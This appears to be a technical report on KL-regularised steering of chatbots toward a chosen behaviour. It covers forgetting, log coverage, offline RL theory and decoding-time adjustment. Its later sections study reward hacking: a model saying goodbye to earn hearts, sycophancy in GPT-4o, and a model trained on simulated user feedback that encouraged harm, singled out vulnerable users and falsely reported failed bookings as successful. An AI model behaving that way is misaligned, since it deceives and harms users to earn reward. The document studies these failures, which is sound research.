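Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the base and tuned models, measured only on the new task, was a good predictor of how much each model forgot. In the language experiments, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. They used forward KL, with the base model first, whereas training usually penalises reverse KL.

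A small image-recognition task helped to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of distance from the base model. A network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the same parity counted as a correct answer. Many different sets of answers were therefore fully correct, and the researchers calculated which was closest to the base network's own outputs. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than RL. An offline method can therefore preserve old abilities if its training text is close to what the base model would write, which isn't guaranteed with ordinary chat logs.

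Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether models trained with RL forget less because they learn from wrong answers. They compared methods with and without a penalty for mistakes, using either answers generated by the model during training or a fixed set of answers. The methods that used newly generated answers stayed closer to the base model, whether or not they penalised mistakes.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. One baseline, fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers, caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain, so using the model's own text isn't enough if that text is out of date. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data.

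In their tests, online RL gave similar combinations of learning and forgetting with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with no KL penalty, except when the Llama models were trained to follow instructions. This is further evidence that training on replies the model has just generated can keep it near its base without an explicit constraint.

Chen and colleagues use a simple simulation to explain why RL forgets less than supervised training. They start with a distribution that has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and train it to shift the second peak. Minimising forward KL, as supervised training does, drew some probability away from the old peak, while minimising reverse KL, as RL does, moved the new peak and left the old one almost intact. When the starting distribution had only one peak, reverse KL forgot slightly more, so RL's advantage depends on the model already having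 some version of the new skill.

Online training can still cause serious forgetting when the reward comes from a learned model. After Lanchantin and colleagues trained their Llama model online on WildChat prompts alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model that had first reached 58.7% through maths training dropped to 33.3% after the same WildChat training. Mixing maths and WildChat prompts from the start avoided the loss and produced a maths score of 57.3%. A cheerfulness score is closer to the WildChat reward than to the correct-answer rewards used in the forgetting studies, so a developer should test a newly cheerful bot on other tasks even if all its training was online.

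### What KL divergence misses

KL divergence reflects every change in probability, even changes that hardly matter. If the base model wrote "I'm" 99% of the time and "I am" the rest, always writing "I am" would add 4.6 nats to the divergence. Gao and colleagues note that some changes increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and that a very small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially.

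A rare reply can become much more common even when the KL divergence from the base model is small. Suppose the base model insults one user in a million and the steered model insults one in a thousand. Insults have become a thousand times as common, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats.

The average can also stay small when the response to a rare message changes a lot. Suppose one message in a thousand is about a death in the family. The base model answers it with a joke 0.1% of the time, and the newly cheerful model does so 90% of the time. The divergence for that message is about 5.9 nats, but if nothing else has changed, the average over all messages is again only about 0.006. An estimate from sampled prompts may miss even that, because a random sample of 256, the number Tang and colleagues used, would contain no message about a death 77% of the time.

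## What must the logged conversations contain?

The log must contain enough examples of the replies that the best steered model would give. Coverage, which theorists also call concentrability, measures this. Write μ for the policy that produced the log and π* for the KL-regularised optimum. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between their probabilities for any reply y in any situation x:

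$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

A value of 1 means the log already contains the best behaviour as often as the steered model would produce it. Higher values mean some important replies are scarce in the log.

Suppose the base model wrote the log in the three-reply example. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the probability of the exuberant reply from 0.10 to 0.66, so C is about 6.6. A log of twenty replies contains the exuberant one twice on average and has a 12% chance of not containing it at all. If support staff wrote the log instead and gave the exuberant reply only 1% of the time, C would be 66, and a log of twenty replies would have an 82% chance of not containing it.

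Logs that cover the optimal policy are much easier to collect than logs that cover every policy that might arise during training, which would have to include insults as well as congratulations. But an algorithm that uses its estimates without adjusting for uncertainty may need that wider coverage, because extrapolation error can make any unrecorded reply look like the best one. Pessimism reduces this need by lowering an estimate when little data supports it. Way Off-Policy learning does something similar by keeping the lowest of several dropout estimates.

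### How much does a KL penalty guarantee?

If the base model generated the log, the KL penalty automatically limits C. The optimal policy multiplies each reply's base probability by e^(r/β)/Z. With rewards between 0 and R, Z is at least 1, so no reply can become more than e^(R/β) times as likely as under the base model. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) proves that a sequence of H steps, each earning up to 1 point, likewise becomes at most e^(H/β) times as likely, provided that each action leads to a predictable next state. Writing a single reply token by token meets that condition.

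The limit can be too large to be useful. For five steps it is 148 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.5 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.1. The ratio gets that high only if the base model almost never produces the best-scoring sequence, in which case the log almost never contains it either.

Even this limit fails when users make the next state unpredictable. Suppose that a bot can tell a joke or give up, and that the base model does each half the time. Each joke works half the time, which earns 1 point and ends the conversation. Otherwise the user shrugs and the bot faces the same choice again. Giving up earns nothing. The total reward never exceeds 1 point, so at β = 1 the limit for predictable users would be e, or about 2.7. The optimal bot tells a joke 67% of the time, 1.34 times as often as the base model, and this factor applies again after every failure. A run of ten failed jokes is therefore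 about 19 times as common as under the base model.

Such runs are rare for either bot. A run of k failures has probability 0.25^k under the base model and about 0.335^k under the optimum. For every k, the base model's probability equals the optimum's probability raised to the power 1.27.

Liu proves that a power law of this kind always holds. If something happens with probability p under the optimum, its probability under the base model is at least

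$$e^{-2.75H/\beta}\,p^{\,1+6H/\beta}.$$

H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so a discount of 0.8 gives H = 5. At β = 10, anything that happens in half of the steered model's conversations must happen in at least 1.6% of the base model's. At β = 1, the guaranteed minimum is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, too small to be useful in practice. Better constants might improve the bound, but Liu also shows that when β is at least H, an extra power of order H/β is unavoidable in some problems.

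### How many conversations does that take?

Liu's sample sizes depend on K, the number of possible combinations of situation and action, and on ε, the acceptable shortfall in reward minus KL penalty. For small ε, some problems require at least on the order of

$$\frac{K\,C\,H^3}{\varepsilon\max\{\varepsilon,\beta\}}$$

logged steps, whatever the algorithm. Poor coverage raises the requirement in proportion to C. While ε is below β, halving the shortfall takes twice as much data. Once β is smaller than ε, it takes four times as much, as in ordinary RL without a KL penalty.

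Liu's pessimistic algorithm matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4H and the logged steps are independent draws. For smaller β, the general guarantee needs an extra factor of about H. If the log consists of the base model's own conversations and β is at least 1.4H, the algorithm also works without any assumption about coverage, using roughly

$$H\left(\frac{KH^3}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)^{1+6H/\beta}$$

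steps. With H = 5 and β = 10, the exponent is 4.

A β of 1.4H is a very strong penalty. No action can become more than about twice as likely in any situation, and the expected discounted KL divergence over a whole conversation stays below 0.72 nats. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a 24-token continuation. Liu acknowledges that at the sample sizes in his simulations, the guaranteed maximum loss is larger than the loss from leaving the base model unchanged. A company can use the formulas to see what makes a log inadequate, but not to work out how many chats to collect.

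### When pessimism makes the difference

A plug-in estimator treats the averages in the log as the true values and calculates the KL-regularised optimum from them. Liu shows that this method can fail badly when the log contains many rare actions and the penalty is weak.

A simplified version of his example has one common reply that pleases 75% of users and 1,000 different jokes that each please 50%. The log contains 1,000 uses of the common reply and one use of each joke. About 500 of the jokes therefore have a 100% success rate in the log. At β = 0.1, the plug-in method gives those jokes 86% of the probability, and the resulting bot pleases only 54% of users. The base model, which divides its replies equally between the common reply and the jokes, pleases 62.5%.

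A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. The version that Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse for single replies uses

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(2SA/\delta)}{N}},$$

where N is how often the log contains the reply in that situation, S and A are the numbers of situations and replies, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With δ = 0.05, the common reply's estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.54, while a joke with one success falls from 1 to −5.5. The bot then uses the common reply almost every time and pleases 75% of users.

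In Liu's full example, the plug-in method loses on average at least 9% of the largest possible future reward, however large the log is, because a larger log also comes with more rare actions. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks toward zero as the log grows. The proof requires β to be below about 1/35 of that largest reward. Liu doesn't know whether pessimism is necessary under stronger penalties, and in one of his simulations the plug-in method did better than both pessimistic versions.

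### Is a KL penalty enough by itself?

Work from 2024 argued that a KL penalty is too weak to replace pessimism, but several later papers proved good guarantees for KL-regularised learning without pessimism. The results are compatible because they differ in how they measure success and treat very large constants.

*The Importance of Online Data* proves that offline DPO can fail unless the log covers the replies of every policy. Its counterexample has three replies, one of which the base model never writes. DPO can fit the other two almost perfectly but leave their probabilities slightly too low. The missing probability goes to the reply the base model never writes, which makes the KL divergence from the base model infinite.

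Online RLHF measures the divergence on the model's own replies. If the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy ends up at most 2R′/β nats from the base model, so the preference data only has to cover policies within that distance. Even this can be demanding, because a policy with a small divergence can still make a rare reply much more probable than it was under the base model. The paper conjectures that RLHF would fail if the data covered only the optimum. Liu's example shows a failure of this kind, though with observed rewards instead of preferences.

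*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes χPO, a method with a stronger penalty than KL. A reward model trained on the base model's replies is accurate on average for those replies, but its possible error on a new policy's replies grows with the χ² divergence between the new policy and the base model. This divergence depends on the probability ratio itself, whereas KL depends only on the ratio's logarithm. χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀). With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the KL optimum can make a reply up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the base model, while the optimum under the new penalty can make it at most roughly 11 times as likely.

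In one example from Huang and colleagues, the base model gives a safe reply worth 0.5 points half the time. Two rare replies each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the size of the log, and a worthless reply has the rest. One rare reply is worth 1 point and the other nothing, but the log often contains neither, so the learner may guess wrongly which is which. With n = 100 and a wrong guess, DPO at a β of about 0.11 gives half of the total probability to the worthless rare reply. Even at its best β, DPO scores only about 0.42 points, compared with 0.47 for χPO at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that DPO can do badly at every β.

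The guarantee for χPO also requires that the base model generated the response pairs, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the network can represent the optimum. Choosing the best β requires knowing the coverage in advance.

The more favourable results for KL are "fast rates", where the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) achieves this rate for single replies with a pessimistic method, and proves that the data requirement must grow with the optimum's coverage coefficient. For a class of stronger penalties that includes χ² but not KL, it shows that the same rate requires neither pessimism nor good coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual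 Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the pessimistic result to forward KL.

Ji and colleagues show that, in their setting, the KL penalty speeds up learning only when its strength β is above about √(SAC/n). The shortfall is roughly SAC/(βn) above that threshold and √(SAC/n) below it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain a fast rate from preference data without pessimism. Their proof relies on a bound that holds when rewards lie between 0 and 1: every possible KL-regularised optimum gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the base model's. This factor multiplies the amount of data required, and is again about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

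The guarantees require more data when conversations have several turns. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* proves a fast rate for ordinary KL-regularised Q-learning, but the bound includes a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10¹³ for H = 5 turns and β = 1. Adding pessimism removes this factor.

Two other papers avoid pessimism in games, which can model preference learning as a contest between two replies. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) requires the log to cover the equilibrium and every way one player could depart from it. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) allows m players, with a factor of e^(m/β).

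| Work | Measure of success | Added pessimism? | Main requirement or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Importance of Online Data*, on DPO | Reward minus KL penalty | No | Data covering every policy |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward alone | Yes, through the χ² penalty | Data covering the policy to be matched |
| Zhao and colleagues, on KL | Reward minus KL penalty | Yes | Data covering the optimum |
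| Wu and colleagues | Reward minus KL penalty | No | A factor of e^(1/β) |
| *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* | Reward minus KL penalty | Optional | A factor of e^(H(H+1)/β) without it |
| Liu | Reward minus KL penalty | Yes | Strong penalty for the best rate |

If β stays fixed and the log keeps growing, e^(1/β) is a constant, and KL regularisation eventually works without added pessimism. But a company that wants a large change in behaviour from a fixed log has to use a small β. The constant can then exceed the number of logged chats, so the warnings from 2024 matter more to that company than the fast rates do.

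### From tables to language models

Several of these theorems assume a tabular learner, which keeps a separate estimate for every combination of situation and reply. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸⁶ possible 20-token strings, so a tabular learner would have almost no relevant data for a new conversation.

Because language models generalise, a log can be much more useful than these counts suggest. Zhao and colleagues replace the count with a measure of how much two reward functions can differ on a new reply when they match on the logged ones. If every plausible reward function scores "well done!" and "congratulations!" alike, examples of one also cover the other. The method requires the true reward function to be among those considered, and the measure can only be approximated for neural networks.

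A model can even generalise to replies that the log doesn't contain. *The Importance of Online Data* gives an example with three replies, in which one reply's numerical features lie exactly halfway between those of the other two. A model that learns that the middle reply beats one extreme can infer that the other extreme is better still. If the replies differed in cheerfulness, a model that learned that friendly beats flat could likewise infer that exuberant beats friendly, which might be wrong.

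Some experimental evidence supports measuring coverage in language models. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) tracks whether a model gives enough probability to rare, high-quality answers. On a graph-reasoning task, this measure predicted the chance of finding a correct answer in N attempts better than KL divergence did. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while KL kept improving.

### Checking a log before training

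A company can start by sorting its logged conversations into situations, such as good news, complaints and bereavement, and counting how often the chosen behaviour appears in each. If a kind of reply makes up 1% of the replies to good news, the company needs about 300 good-news conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating the share of users who like it to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 examples, and so about 10,000 good-news conversations. The examples should include failures as well as successes, and some should continue long enough to show what helped after a cheerful reply annoyed someone.

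The effective sample size, calculated next, estimates how many logged replies would still have a substantial influence after steering. If the base model wrote the log, each reply in a situation gets the weight w = e^(r/β), and the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². In the three-reply example at β = 0.5, 1,000 logged replies have an effective sample size of about 217. For logs from other sources, the weights need the same correction as in exponential weighting.

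The effective sample size can be misleading when the best reply is missing from the log. If the same log contained no exuberant replies, its effective sample size would rise to about 519 because the remaining weights are more even. Chen and Zhang point out that nobody can check whether data covers an unknown optimum. They suggest measuring coverage around the known reference policy instead, but with only one player their condition would require the log to cover every policy.

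A company knows what behaviour it wants, so staff can write 50 replies of that kind to a range of real messages, search the log for similar replies in similar situations, and read how users responded. If they find few matches, the log would need fewer such examples with a larger β, but the model's behaviour would change less.

New replies can also help, even if nobody has scored them. HyPO, the method proposed in *The Importance of Online Data*, trains on logged preference pairs with DPO but measures the KL penalty on new, unscored replies. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, it reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. The new replies limit drift, but they don't show whether users would like kinds of reply that are missing from the logs.

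Scoring new replies can provide that information, but only if the model sometimes produces the desired behaviour. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained models online on a competition maths problem, rewarding only success. A model that had first learned the correct derivation reached about 85%, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely produced a full solution. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) adds that online progress depends on the current model's coverage, which can change during training. If neither the log nor the model contains the behaviour, staff can write examples and fine-tune the model on them before reinforcement learning begins.

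## Does the model learn the chosen behaviour or only what was rewarded?

A model learns whatever earns the reward, which can differ from the chosen behaviour even when the model's scores look perfect. Users' reactions are an especially risky reward, because a model can get good reactions by flattering or deceiving people. A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, but it doesn't correct a faulty reward.

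### Controls over steering strength

The reward sets the direction of steering, and three other controls set its strength. Developers choose the KL coefficient for training. When the model generates text, they choose the reward token if it was trained with return conditioning, or the advantage weight if it was trained with ILQL.

The reward token can give poor control over the reward a model actually earns. Snell and colleagues tried twelve target rewards on the image-guessing task with the yes/no penalty. A target of −11 produced an average reward of −10.57, and a target of −5 produced −10.30. The average rose substantially only at the highest targets, reaching −8.15 for a target of −1 and −6.70 for a target of 0.

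The advantage weight worked more smoothly. The table shows results for ILQL models trained to write harmless Reddit comments. A score of 0 means harmless, −5 moderately toxic and −10 toxic. Entropy measures how varied the comments are, and it is zero if the model always writes the same one.

| Advantage weight | Toxicity score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.15 | 290 |
| 4 | −0.47 | 151 |
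| 8 | −0.12 | 79 |
| 16 | −0.01 | 15 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 2 |

In a small user study, people judged the comments at a weight of 4 to be more diverse than those at 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons. They rated 4 of 164 comments toxic at a weight of 4, none at 32, and 43 of 159 from ordinary fine-tuning. For a chatbot, the lower weight looks like the better compromise.

A higher weight doesn't always raise the reward. When one-step RL learned from real upvotes, its score fell from 6.23 at a weight of 1 to 0.09 at a weight of 8, because at 8 it wrote the same unpopular comment every time. With an infinite weight, ILQL got its best score with the yes/no penalty but lost every game of Wordle.

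### Changing the strength without retraining

Developers can also change the effective KL coefficient after training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. The ratio π\*/π₀ equals exp(r/β) apart from a constant, so raising it to a power λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ:

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

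In the three-reply example, the model trained at β = 1 gives the exuberant reply a probability of 0.34. Setting λ to 2 raises this to 0.66, the same as training at β = 0.5, and setting λ to 0.5 lowers it to 0.20.

To generate text, the base model and the steered model each compute their logits, the raw scores that become token probabilities. The system then samples the next token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda h_{\text{steered}}+(1-\lambda)h_{\text{base}}\big],$$

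where h stands for a model's logits. At λ = 0 this is the base model, at λ = 1 it is the steered model, and above 1 it goes beyond the steered model. The result is only approximate, because the formula holds for whole replies while the system mixes one token at a time. It also assumes that training reached the optimum, which PPO often fails to do.

The approximation was still good in tests. Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then tried λ from 0.5 to 10. PaLM 2 judged the summaries, and the model's win rates stayed close to those of models retrained at each matching β. Both sets of results showed that the original penalty was too strong.

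High values of λ can damage the text. When a user asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and refused at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but ran some words together. In another test, which rewarded summaries of a certain length, their quality fell as the length reward rose. λ sets how strongly the reward influences the model, so changing it can't fix a bad reward.

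Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find a good β and then retraining once at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixture, and its framework also allows adjustment while the model is in use.

A similar method can steer a model toward a goal its developers chose only after training. In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) combine a frozen policy π₀ with a second policy ρ, trained for the new goal, in two ways. A "product of experts" gives each action a probability proportional to π₀^α ρ^(1−α). A KL-regularised update treats ln ρ as the reward and penalises distance from π₀ with weight β. For policies with normally distributed actions, they prove that both methods have the same average action when β =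 α/(1 − α). Their simulated robots always took the average action, so the two methods behaved identically.

The two methods are only partly equivalent for a chatbot. With the same α and β, they rank the possible tokens in the same order, but the product of experts spreads its probability more evenly. A chatbot that always picks the top token would write the same text with either method, while one that samples would write more varied text with the product of experts.

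On the simulated robots, the best combined policy beat the frozen one in four of twelve tests, made no clear difference in five and did worse in three. In all three losses, the new goal was mainly speed and the robot was already close to its top speed. The clearer benefit was protection from a bad second policy. When ρ was random, the combination stayed close to the frozen policy, while averaging the two policies' settings led to collapse.

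### What else changes?

Snell and colleagues also scored their Reddit models on rewards that those models had not trained on.

| Trained for | Toxicity score | Predicted upvotes, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | 0.0 | 9.07 |
| Real upvotes | −5.00 | 9.83 |
| Predicted upvotes | −5.00 | 10.0 |

Training for upvotes produced comments that the filter scored as moderately toxic, and training against toxicity produced comments that the classifier predicted would be popular. These results do not necessarily mean that popularity encourages toxicity or that harmlessness brings popularity.

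A simpler explanation may be that the scores describe only one or two comments, and a different popular comment might have been harmless. Both scores of −5.00 have a standard error of zero, so the filter must have given every comment the same label. At the weights that earned the most upvotes, the two models also had an entropy of only about 0.2 nats, which means each wrote almost the same comment every time.

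A KL penalty would probably have helped. If the base model writes a certain comment once in a thousand times, a model that always writes it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model. A lower advantage weight also helps. At a weight of 1, the model trained on predicted upvotes still scored 8.38, with an entropy of 25 nats. An offline check could also have caught the repetition, which anyone would have noticed after reading twenty of the comments.

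One-step RL probably got its perfect toxicity scores by writing mostly empty comments, which can't be toxic. Snell and colleagues used BERTScore to compare the models' comments with real ones, and most models scored around 0.8. Even irrelevant English text should score well above zero. But One-step RL scored 0.14 at a weight of 16 and exactly 0 at a weight of 32, the two settings with perfect toxicity scores. ILQL scored 0.77 at a weight of 32, so most of its harmless comments did contain text.

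### Rewarding what the other speaker says

If a model is rewarded for what the other speaker says, rather than for its own words, it must learn what its replies lead people to say. The yes/no penalty in the image-guessing task was based on the other speaker's words.

The table compares ILQL models trained on each version of the reward. Each unwanted answer had a 2-point penalty, so dividing the extra penalty by 2 gives the approximate number of unwanted answers per dialogue.

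| Trained with | Original reward | "Yes" or "no" answers | Answers caught by the broader penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −5.21 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Yes/no penalty | −5.41 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Broader penalty | −5.29 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The models learned to influence their partner's answers. The narrow penalty almost eliminated "yes" and "no", but it left more than one answer like "I can't tell" or "no it isn't" per dialogue. The broader penalty removed more of these, but it was cruder. It searched for "no" anywhere in an answer, so, applied literally, it would also penalise answers containing the word "snow".

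The original reward stayed about the same with either penalty, so neither made the conversations more useful for identifying the image. In one published dialogue, the model with the yes/no penalty asked "what color is her hair?" twice. Repeating the question avoided a penalty, but it got the same answer and so added no information.

The model could change the simulated partner's answers only by asking a different question. With real users, a model can also get a better reaction by agreeing with them, hiding bad news or saying goodbye at the right moment.

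### Hearts as a reward

Meta tested a reward based on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The team trained a classifier on a million logged replies to predict which would get one, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They used this combined reward to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model online, with a KL penalty, on new replies it wrote during training rather than on the logged ones.

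The team then released three versions to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. This gain was very unlikely to be due to chance, while the evidence for the smaller gain was weaker (p = 0.034). The steered models became more cheerful, according to both a sentiment classifier and the team's reading, without writing longer replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

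The steered models also learned to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they leave, and logged messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both steered models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Han and colleagues report no visible exploitation at the lower weight, although in one of their samples that version answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

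The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% despite the KL penalty, probably because this increase requires a divergence of only about 0.017 nats. A penalty strong enough to prevent it would also have prevented most of the change in tone.

The heart classifier couldn't have caught the fault either. Its high scores for goodbyes had caused the problem, so more goodbyes would have raised the score. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with live heart rates across ten earlier models, but none of those had been trained to maximise its score. Other offline checks could have caught the fault. The helpfulness score fell before the live test, and counting farewells in replies to greetings would have exposed the exploit. Han and colleagues write that their models gained up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in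 helpfulness.

They tried lowering the weight on hearts, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They also suggest counting hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores. This should discourage goodbyes in the middle of a conversation, but they leave testing it to future work.

### Thumbs-up and flattery

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined a new reward for thumbs-up ratings with changes to memory and the training data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

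OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it judged its small user trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal it had used in training. If people like flattery, both the training and the trial will reward it. An offline test could have caught the problem by using prompts in which users state false beliefs or bad plans and measuring how often the model agreed. A KL penalty would have been a weaker safeguard, because chatbots already agree with users often, and agreeing somewhat more often adds little divergence.

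OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users. These measures address the failure, but the company's account includes no results for them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

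### From flattery to manipulation

A model can learn behaviour worse than flattery if users reward that behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model held new conversations and was trained on the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of them. The researchers used KTO, which is similar to DPO but learns from single replies labelled good or bad. Like DPO, KTO compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, and they set its coefficient to 0.1.

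The model started out almost entirely harmless, but within a few rounds it learned to do harm in all four test settings. It encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or become violent. It agreed with extreme political views. When users were unsure about a harmful choice, it left out the drawbacks. In the booking test, a hidden tool always failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

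In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else normal advice. Average KL divergence would hide this, as it would with the rare messages about a death in the family, because a shift of 6 nats for the vulnerable users would add only 0.12 nats to the average.

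Standard benchmarks missed much of the harm too. Sycophancy and toxicity scores often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, they matched the original model's scores. A language model judge did better when it read conversations like those used in training. It detected open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler steering. Developers therefore need to test the model with the kinds of user who appear in training and look at the results for each group separately.

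Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into training. This improved benchmark scores but did little to fix the behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. They also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. This often helped, and in the booking test it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

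These results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often the resulting behaviour occurs with real people. The ratings came from language models instructed to act as users, and some scenarios were artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. Similar behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one model.

### Can a KL penalty stop sycophancy from growing?

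A KL penalty can slow the growth of sycophancy but can't reverse the reward's preference for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for the KL-regularised optimum. Consider a user who states a false belief. Training multiplies the base model's odds of agreeing by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{correct}\big]},$$

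where the averages run over the base model's agreeing and correcting replies. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient.)

Suppose the base model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.2 points more than every correction. Agreement rises to 34% with a KL penalty weight of β = 1 and to 76% with β = 0.1. It rises slightly even with β = 10. Shapira and colleagues prove that whenever agreeing replies score higher on average, sycophancy increases under any sufficiently strong but finite penalty.

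A strong penalty can also hide a problem that appears when developers weaken it. Suppose corrections always score 0.5 points, while agreeing replies score 0.2 points nine times in ten and 1.2 points otherwise. Agreeing replies score lower on average, and training at β = 1 reduces agreement from 30% to 27%. At β = 0.1, training heavily favours the few agreeing replies that score 1.2, and agreement rises to 98%. A sycophancy test at one setting is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves at another, including a setting reached by changing λ at generation.

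Such rewards are plausible because people often prefer agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreement, and that this bias predicted which way behaviour changed.

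They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above the base model's level. For a single prompt, the smallest such penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio above, which is 0.2 points in the first example and 0.47 points in the second at β = 0.1. Among all policies that keep agreement at or below the base model's level, the resulting policy is provably the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF solution. The method requires a reliable way to tell when the user is wrong and when the model has agreed.

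The remedy also leaves any sycophancy that the model had before preference training, which may be most of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a personal-advice benchmark, the three pretrained models scored 41–53%. Their scores rose to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then changed them by at most 4 points.

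These results weaken the case for relying on a KL penalty. If the instruction-tuned model already flatters users, a penalty for moving away from it helps preserve the flattery. The results don't show that users' reactions are a safe reward, because the preference stage in these models used DPO or a similar method on prepared pairs instead of live thumbs-up ratings.

Yang and colleagues recommend selecting better data from pretraining onwards, but their evidence for this is indirect. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that could raise or lower sycophancy, and the datasets that activated it most strongly all came from supervised fine-tuning. They caution that this doesn't prove the data caused the behaviour. Before steering a chatbot toward cheerfulness, a developer can still use their basic method of running the same sycophancy test on the starting model and each later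 version.
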